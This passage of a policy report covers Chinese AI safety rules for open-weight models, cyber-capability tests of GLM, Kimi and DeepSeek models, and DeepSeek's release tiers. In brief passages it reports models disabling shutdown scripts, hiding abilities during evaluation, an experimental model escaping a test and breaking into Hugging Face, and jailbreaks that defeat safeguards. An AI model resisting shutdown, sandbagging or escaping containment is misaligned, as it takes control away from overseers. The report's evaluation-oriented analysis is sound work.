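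Another measure in version 2.0 would do more to make open models safer, though TC260 presents it as a response to a different problem, the risk that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The committee asked developers to exclude sensitive data in those fields from training. Bengio and colleagues also consider this filtering promising, and its protection carries over to downloaded copies of the model.

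The same passage contains the main objection to filtering, one that Tse and colleagues also raise. TC260 worried that extremists could get weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. A user could still do this with a filtered model, but would have to find the document first.

In version 2.0, TC260 also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" to address loss of control in extreme situations. A company that runs a downloaded model can install both, but the original developer cannot activate them on someone else's computer.

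### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 discusses both open and closed models under the heading "unreliable safety mechanisms" (安全机制不可靠). The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so the heading covers both accidents and attacks.

TC260 first criticises closed models. It says that their developers design the safeguards alone, that the rules are opaque, and that the safeguards are difficult for outsiders to audit, can't be adjusted by users, and are poor at distinguishing between situations. It then says that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards on open models (被解除、削弱或绕过), and that these models cannot be updated and repaired as a whole (无法实现全局更新修复).

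In version 2.0, published in 2025, TC260 described what happens downstream, where flaws spread and criminals train their own models. In 2026 it instead describes the property of open weights that makes this possible. The new sentence does not mention criminals, but it adds that copies cannot be repaired, which neither of the 2025 hazards states outright. This also explains why inherited defects are so persistent, so it strengthens the earlier argument even where the earlier wording has been dropped.

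Two of the four claims that Bengio and colleagues make about open weights, those on safeguards and recall, have counterparts in that sentence. TC260 agrees almost exactly on safeguards. But Bengio and colleagues rank open and closed models by how easily their safeguards can be removed, while TC260 lists faults of each without saying which are worse. A regulator could conclude from TC260's account that a closed foreign model nobody can audit is at least as troubling as an open Chinese one.

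Nearby entries in the risk list apply to open-weight models, though not only to them. Attackers may tamper with a model's weights or plant back doors, and faults in computing infrastructure may let someone steal weights. TC260 also lists the risk that countries will abuse export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. Weights already on a Chinese company's own machines can't be cut off this way, which gives Chinese readers a security argument for open models.

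A box on unexpected behaviour describes models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that hid their abilities after they detected that they were being evaluated. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and published them before the DeepSeek tests of October and November. The box does not distinguish between open and closed models.

TC260 gives cyberattacks much more attention in the new edition. Under "spread of cyberattack capability" (网络攻击能力扩散), it writes that AI greatly lowers the technical threshold for an attack, that a person can now direct a complex attack in ordinary language, and that attackers could build autonomous weapons and pass them on. In a second entry, it warns that defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail, and that uneven AI development will upset the balance of security between those who have the best systems and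 those who do not. A third covers AI agents that attack a system on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

In the "Spread" entry, TC260 describes the spread as a result of AI getting better and easier to use. It doesn't mention published weights, which would fit naturally there because they put the capability on any machine that can run the model. A reader has to combine this entry with the one on removable safeguards to get the argument that Bengio and colleagues make explicitly.

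Version 3.0 groups its developer guidelines by stage of an AI system's life. One set covers model research and development, and others cover building and deploying an application, running it, and using it. A company such as DeepSeek falls under the first set when it trains a model and under the others when it runs its own chatbot. Publishing a model's weights happens between these stages and has no heading of its own, whereas agents have a nine-page appendix in the Chinese text.

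The state broadcaster CNR likewise says companies should build safety into the design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal (退出) of a product. An open-weight developer can do this for the first three stages, but it can operate and withdraw only its own service, not the copies of its model that others run. Either operators who have never dealt with the developer take over the remaining duties for those copies, or nobody does.

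### Grading a model that can help with cyberattacks

TC260 wants measures to match the grade of a risk. In its principles for version 3.0, it grades risks by application scenario (应用场景), level of intelligence (智能化水平) and scale of application (应用规模), but not by openness.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has a new coding model that can find flaws in software and write working attacks. The developer could offer the model as a service to 5 million programmers, with filters and account checks, or publish the weights, which people would download 20,000 times in the first month.

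| Criterion | Guarded service | Published weights | What openness does to the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Mostly code review, with attacks filtered | Whatever each user chooses | Raises it if the assessor counts foreseeable attacks |
| Level of intelligence | High | The same on the day of release | Nothing at first |
| Scale of application | 5 million users | 20,000 downloads | Lowers it if the assessor counts only downloads |

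Openness therefore affects the grade only indirectly. It can raise the grade through the scenario, because an assessor can no longer assume that the model will be used only for code review. It can also lower the grade if scale is counted literally, even though the open version is the one that criminals can use unmonitored. Counting the users of every derivative product would avoid that reduction, but the developer cannot know that number.

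The number of users is a poor guide to risks such as a serious cyberattack, which may need only one competent group with one copy of the model. It works better for harms such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, where twice as many users probably means about twice as much harm.

The intelligence criterion has a different gap. It would catch a leading general model but could miss a small one trained only to break into industrial control systems, which might rate low on a general scale. Other people can also make an open model more capable after release by adding tools and training it further, so the assessor would have to grade how capable the model could become, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

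In the Chinese text, TC260 ends its list of three criteria with 等 (*deng*, "and so on"), so the list is open-ended. An assessor could improve on it by also considering whether safeguards can be removed, or whether the developer can still correct the model, without contradicting the principle. Two assessors acting in good faith could then give the same release different grades.

The criteria suit applications better than models. Sheehan and Singer write that TC260 wanted each sector's regulators to adapt the grading in version 2.0 to their own field. A banking regulator can grade a loan-approval system because it knows what the system does and whom it affects. Model weights on Hugging Face belong to no sector until somebody uses them, and by then the developer has already decided to publish them.

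Officials' actions are at least consistent with a grading in which openness does not raise a model's risk grade. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider their open distribution an unacceptable risk. It is possible, however, that nobody graded these models by TC260's criteria.

### Repair without recall, and no stated baseline

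The phrase about repair in version 3.0 is close to the Report's point about irreversibility. *Quanju* (全局) here refers to all the copies of a model, and the phrase means that a developer cannot send a correction to every one of them. The Report makes the broader point that no one can take the copies back.

The distinction barely matters for an honest user, such as a hospital that wants the repaired version of a flawed model but doesn't receive it automatically. A criminal would refuse the repair, and could defeat even a perfect system for sending updates to every copy by disconnecting the machine. TC260's wording therefore fits the defect argument inherited from the earlier editions better than it fits deliberate misuse.

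Chinese specialists make the fuller argument. Cheung and Wang write that nobody can recall published weights, and that neither developers nor regulators can track modified files. They report that Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised this concern at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Ignorance of the point in China therefore can't explain the less complete wording in version 3.0.

Open-weight release also fits awkwardly with TC260's own principles. The committee wants regulators to use sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can try a new product with "room for error and correction" (容错纠错空间). It also wants monitoring, quick response and governance that "runs alongside" (随行伴跑) the technology. This approach is sensible for a service that a company can change quickly. Once a model's weights are published, that room for correction is gone, so much of what governance can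 do has to happen before release. A sandbox could still help if a developer first ran the model inside one as a hosted service, in a staged release like that of GLM-5.3.

In its passages about open models, the AI Safety Governance Framework makes comparative claims about risk without stating a baseline, which leaves the marginal risk unclear. It states that open models make it "easier" to train malicious ones and that AI "lowers" the threshold for cyberattacks, but doesn't specify whether the comparison is with last year's open model or with no AI. In the fraud example, the increase was 10 successes against the first baseline and 40 against the second. Version 3.0 covers open and closed models side by side, but this doesn't resolve the question because TC260 compares their kinds of fault, not amounts of harm.

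Outside the framework, a senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) made a Chinese version of the marginal argument, telling Cheung and Wang in July 2026 that publishing the weights of the most advanced Chinese models changes little. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run the models on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which has the computing power, already has stronger models of its own.

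That argument has a stated baseline, but its scope is narrow. It covers threats to only one country, and mainly those that require a state's resources. A criminal group that rents enough processors to run one copy could do a great deal of damage without threatening national security, and it couldn't use American laboratories' private models instead. The engineer also works for a company that publishes weights.

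### Which standards bind anyone

Binding rules on open models would likely appear in the standards that TC260 develops from parts of the framework. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 issued a draft "AI Safety Standards System" that set out the standards needed to apply the framework. Sheehan and Singer report that standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025.

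The labelling standard is mandatory for service providers, so a company that runs a downloaded Qwen model for the public in China has to label the output. The standard does not apply to private users of the same weights.

The other documents impose less, and none of them is specifically about publishing weights:

| Document | Date | Status | Use for open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice guidelines on AI emergency response | September 2025 | Voluntary | Help organisations to classify and respond to incidents |
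| Standard on categorising and grading AI risks | Call for drafters in September 2025 | In preparation | Could make openness a criterion |
| Work on guardrails and agent safety | Priorities for 2026 | Planned standards | Could guide companies that run open models |

The grading standard is the most important one to follow. TC260 invited organisations to help draft it ten days after releasing version 2.0. In April 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the committee listed the "classification and grading" of AI application security among its priorities for the year. The word "application" suggests that the standard will again grade uses rather than releases. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new group in this field, which first met on 31 March, and has asked it to anticipate frontier risks. His laboratory co-wrote the framework whose companion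 document sets separate conditions for open weights, so at least one person with influence over the standards is familiar with the idea of treating open weights separately.

A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI, but AI Safety in China concluded that it created no new binding duties for AI developers. Cheung and Wang found in August 2026 that proposals to control open weights by tier had not reached legislation. Export controls followed that autumn, though Concordia AI described them as "not the end of open weight".

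For now, the binding rules apply mostly to those who offer AI to the Chinese public, whatever model they use. This places some responsibility on providers, who can still act after a model's weights are released, and a good guardrail standard would specify how they should do so. The approach does little about a fraud gang that runs models on its own processors, or a hospital abroad whose supplier is unaware of TC260.

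## Tests of Chinese open-weight models by British, American and independent evaluators

Chinese rules apply to companies that serve the public in China, but people in other countries run the same weights. Evaluators in Britain, the United States and Japan have tested the models, mainly for their ability to hack. The most detailed results come from AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body within the standards institute NIST. These results cover models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, with no separate results for Alibaba's Qwen. AISI picked open-weight models that might be the most capable at hacking. This selection suits a search for the worst case but leaves out Qwen, the most downloaded family.

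### The British estimate of four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the institute's first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. AISI gives both kinds of model the same tasks and counts the months between the releases of open and closed models that score about the same.

It used two kinds of task. The first was a set of 70 short problems in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. Of these, 18 need only a general technical background, 25 need one to three years of security experience, 19 need up to ten years, and 8 need more than that. Each model had five attempts at each problem.

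The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must break into by itself. In "The Last Ones", the model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) each.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
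|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short problems | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Short problems | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

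The headline range of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models. In the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than this range suggests, because Sonnet 4.5 was behind the best closed models of its day.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short problems. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The test can't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

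For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Those tests were internal, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing is real, but the newer figure is consistent with the International AI Safety Report's "less than one year" for general ability.

The open models were also cheaper. On problems that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and running the weights on private machines would cost a different amount.

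V4-Pro's refusals gave little protection. They were few, mostly in reverse engineering, and did not stop AISI from completing its tests. AISI adds that options a closed provider keeps, such as monitoring and withdrawal, "are lost permanently" after an open release.

### American tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, which NIST announced in 2025, found that the company's models lagged behind the best American ones. In November of that year, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put the model's overall capabilities about eight months behind the frontier.

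That is longer than AISI's five months for V4-Pro on short hacking problems. The two figures measure different things, since the American one covers several fields. To combine them, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It assumes that model *i* has an ability θᵢ, that task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, then finds when American models reached the same ability as the Chinese model. On its charts, a 400-point increase means a tenfold increase in the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one and solves it about 91% of the time. The method can rate a model that took only some of the tests, but it describes each model by a single number, so a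 model that is strong in one field and weak in another looks average.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a percentage score for each benchmark. ExploitBench, made at Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. CTF-Archive is a set of capture-the-flag problems, PortBench tests software engineering, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science.

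| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The five models score almost the same in science because the test has become too easy to separate them. At writing cyberattacks, Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April 2026, scores more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. A general index that includes many such saturated tests can therefore make open models look closer to closed models in hacking than they are.

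CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6 (February 2026). AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its own short problems, which CAISI did not use. Together, the two results are better evidence of that similarity than either is alone.

CAISI also downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so a hosting service's filters could not have affected the answers, as they might have in the Chinese tests of DeepSeek. But CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

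### When GLM-5.2 refused and when it didn't

GLM-5.2 refused most of the time on 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of harmful output, a working attack, but include no stated harmful purpose. Security professionals make such requests every day, so refusals based on wording rarely hinder honest users but also do little to stop malicious ones.

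The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and that the model attempted every one. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both fields, though it lacked a complete set of hacking scores for Opus 4.7.

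The evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded the answers on compliance and detail but did not check whether they were correct, so a wrong answer could score as high as a correct one.

GLM-5.2 also did well at protecting honest users from outside attackers. CAISI tested whether hostile text hidden in an email, calendar entry or document could take over an agent running on the model. None of 31 public attacks worked, and the model held out longer than other open models against attacks designed for it.

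### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Unlike Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro, it appeared in time to affect the release. Moonshot went ahead with the release, and TechInformed reports that the licence lets users modify and redistribute the model.

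| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program (of 41) | No figure given | 0 | 20 on average |

The 76% figure comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), which notes that the institutes did not name the American models. GLM-5.2's 24% is slightly higher than the 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points may not mean much.

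Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts and reached about step 15 on average in the other nine. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the attack three months earlier, in April. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, but one success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can run the model repeatedly and privately.

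UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They found that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks.

Kimi K3's size limits who can run it privately. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes, more than four times the memory of the machine Shanghai AI Laboratory used for its tests.

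### GLM-5.3 and the trouble with a single score

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro 0813 had left open whether GLM-5.3 belongs in the baseline for DeepSeek's decision to release that model. It doesn't, because nobody could yet download GLM-5.3 when DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August.

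Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The model first scored 0.61 out of 16, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 2.80. When the evaluators read the logs, they found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted its code for scoring. They corrected how the test software passed information to the model and reran the test. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, and Claude Opus 4.8, included for comparison, scored 5.22.

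GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 7 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 had not done so in any. Running all 41 tasks cost about $679. If the institute had stopped after the first run, it would have reported that the new model was harmless compared with the old one. On 2 October, it had published a note saying that the ability to write advanced attacks had spread to open models only to a limited extent. Four weeks later, that conclusion was out of date.

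Other evaluators broadly agree. Z.ai's own figure was about 8.70, and CAISI's was about 9.8, though CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, had earlier found that GLM-5.2 did best on short, bounded tasks. Irregular then tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer scenarios, each requiring a chain of dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had first observed this kind of progress about eight months earlier in GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

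### When might open models match GPT-6 Astra?

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. The model's cyber safeguards were disabled, and the set-up had mistakenly given it extra starting access. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. Unlike The Last Ones, the network had no deliberately planted way in.

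If the lag of four to seven months held, open models would reach the same level between January and April 2027. This is arithmetic and not a forecast. Other estimates of the lag move the date:

- Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a hacking index from the research organisation Epoch AI and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months back. That gives March to April 2027.
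- Lyptus Research, whose study of 291 tasks The Decoder describes, found a lag of about 5.7 months. That gives late February or March.
- AISI's older range of six to ten months gives March to July.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. That would give December 2026, but the comparison is of general ability.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The longer cyber estimates suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general, so the 93-day figure is the least useful of the four.

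The advance made by Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, allows a rough check of the estimated lag of four to seven months, although AISI warned in July that its own estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat that advance. A lag of that length implies that an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November. GLM-5.3 came out in August and scored 52% on ExploitBench in the Japanese test and 61% by CAISI's more generous count, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's July figures. The estimate therefore held for writing attacks. It fit less well on Epoch AI's broader index, where a lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

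The calculation could also be wrong because strong open models may be released months apart. If one released in January 2027 falls slightly short of GPT-6 Astra and the next comes in April, the lag for that level of ability is seven months. A developer might also reach that level but not publish the weights. And if Astra's advance came from an amount of computing power that open developers can't afford, past lags are a poor guide.

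There are also reasons to expect an earlier date. By AISI's measure, the lag has been shrinking, and AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of task it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5, measured by how long the task takes a human. The length of task that the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress, which is more than the lag. The study measured this gain in a closed model, but if cheap open models gain as much, a patient attacker could partly make up for the lag by paying for more tokens.

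### Benchmarks and real attacks

A high score on these tests doesn't mean a model can break into a defended company. UK AISI and CAISI point out that The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The Japanese institute ran V8 by itself, without a browser's sandbox and other protections, so an attack that succeeded there might fail against a real browser.

Contaminated training data can also inflate scores, since the 41 flaws in ExploitBench are publicly known. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Irregular concluded that remembered code had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined, either by giving the model its first clue or by confirming something it had already found. Irregular had seen the same in closed models.

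These objections weaken the case that the models can defeat strong defences, but they do less to weaken the claim that open models can produce working attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, GLM-5.3, on current software. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the fix is visible in the public code before users receive the update, while their browsers are still unprotected. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

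Criminal use is harder to establish. 日本時事新聞 mentions reports that attackers ran an open-weight model on cloud machines they had hijacked. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Neither source establishes how much harm open models have caused, and a wave of disclosures partly reflects defenders finding flaws before attackers do.

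The tests can also understate a model's danger. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it run code and act on its own. An evaluator tries one or a few such setups, but once the weights are released, thousands of people can try others. The Japanese result shows how much the setup can matter.

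### Closed models are misused too

Anthropic has documented cases of criminals using Claude to break into networks, which Saxe cites in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* says terrorist groups have got past the safeguards of commercial chatbots to plan attacks. The baseline for judging an open model should include this misuse, which makes the risk the model adds smaller than a comparison with a perfectly guarded service would suggest.

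There is still some added risk, because Anthropic could see those criminals and act against them. Saxe argues that most criminal groups aren't held back by any one task, and that a private assistant that helps with many tasks could change how they work.

Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. Hall reports that American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model, which The Next Web identifies as GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both may be right about their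 own cases, since Hugging Face has security engineers who can use an open model and many hospitals do not.

### Evaluators with an interest in the result

CAISI has a stake in the results of its evaluations. NIST says that CAISI helps to "secure and advance American leadership", and describes CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which tells CAISI to publish assessments of Chinese frontier models. CAISI could be tempted to make Chinese models look weak, which would make American companies look better, or dangerous, which would discourage people from using the models.

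CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models and was probably the best open model at its release. But it disputed Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI measured it significantly below Opus 4.6 on a private software test that couldn't have been in its training data. Outsiders can't repeat that test to check the result.

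Results are more reassuring when evaluators with different interests agree. Z.ai had good reason to report a high ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 and the Japanese institute had no obvious reason to, yet Z.ai reported 8.70 and the institute reported 8.34. Their agreement covers ability at one kind of task, not every claim about safeguards.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against guarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models. The GLM-5.3 result points in the same direction as Irregular's and SaferAI's findings. The claim that Claude withstood every attack deserves more caution, because Anthropic knows its own defences and chose the attacks.

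### The added risk, and the missing comparison

The British and American institutes tested American models with the provider's filters off, so their finding that Kimi K3 was well behind compares only the models' capabilities. Opus 4.7's safeguards prevented SaferAI from finishing a benchmark. Papadatos argues that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

Each release improved on earlier open models. Kimi K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and got six steps further into the network. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 scored about two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. All three models came out between mid-June and the end of August 2026. Bengio and colleagues warned that small increases could accumulate across releases but gave no real example. These models are an example of ability accumulating, although the last increase was not small and nobody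 has shown that harm rose as well.

These evaluations lack several things that would help measure that harm. CAISI didn't retrain the models to remove refusals, and AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from them. The biology tests measured only whether the models would answer. The cyber tests, like Shanghai AI Laboratory's, had the model work alone. To estimate the marginal risk of GLM-5.3, an evaluator could give the same hacking tasks to comparable groups of people, some with GLM-5.3, some with the best open model available before it and some with a closed model that has safeguards, and count how many in each group succeed.

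## DeepSeek's December 2026 conditions for releasing weights

Most outside tests of Chinese models came too late to affect whether the developer published the weights. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its internal rules, the "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary", in the Transparency Center on its website. The summary sets out what DeepSeek will test before releasing weights and when it will withhold them.

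The document was gone by the next day. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows the web page before and after the removal, relying on copies that users had saved. It gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be revising the text or may have reconsidered the terms. The terms are public knowledge, but it isn't clear that DeepSeek still stands by them.

### The case for openness

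DeepSeek begins by recommitting to open weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of its reasons. DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research, drive economic innovation, let outsiders check how a model behaves, and let users keep their data on their own premises. It adds that defenders can adapt an open model to their needs, which makes them less dependent on any single system that might fail. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its summer break-in fits this last argument.

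The International AI Safety Report lists most of the same benefits. DeepSeek goes further in saying that it aims to manage the risks of releasing weights while preserving the value of doing so, and that it does not regard openness itself as a risk (reported in 赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

DeepSeek's earlier language was more general. In the explainer *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, it wrote of promoting "technological inclusivity through openness, transparency, and security" and explained to users how its models work, partly to help them avoid the risks of improper use.

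### Separate approvals for the service and the weights

DeepSeek distributes models through its website and API, and as downloadable weights. Under the policy, each channel needs its own approval, so a model that DeepSeek has cleared for its hosted service doesn't automatically qualify for download. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that this is because the downloaded weights don't include the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers.

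The assessments cover four areas:

- **Cyberattacks**, meaning a model's ability to mount them on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, meaning help with any stage of a weapon, from design and acquisition to release.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning persuasion or deception that sways large populations or powerful decision-makers.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek counts self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals under this heading.

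In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because, as 刘 reports, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is also inclined to.

The assessment of a model's protections will often differ between DeepSeek's service and the published weights. For any model whose weights it plans to publish, DeepSeek switches off the service's guardrails and repeats the tests in all four areas. A week earlier, Concordia AI had found that V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script far more often without guardrails.

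### Three tiers and two yardsticks

DeepSeek then compares the model, area by area, with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading closed models. The comparison puts it in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Position in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
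| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek examines how close the model comes to an intolerable outcome. The five red lines come from version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

DeepSeek uses the strongest model already available for download as a baseline for marginal risk. In the fraud example, the baseline is the best existing open model, not the internet alone. If criminals can already download a better model, a weaker one should add little risk, so DeepSeek allows its release with routine checks.

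That reasoning assumes the better model is just as easy to use. Kimi K3 needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory. A hypothetical model with 30 billion weights would need about 30 gigabytes, so far more people could run it, but it would still be in L1 if it scored just below Kimi K3. Price can matter too. At the prices in AISI's network test, an attacker could buy almost 40 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with the more capable GLM-5.2.

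The comparison with closed models, by contrast, resembles the bottom row of the fraud table, which compared abilities and ignored the closed model's safeguards. Criminals can't download GPT-6 Astra, so its existence doesn't reduce what they would gain from an open model of nearly equal ability. The comparison makes some sense as a measure of defenders' readiness, because they can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before an open model catches up.

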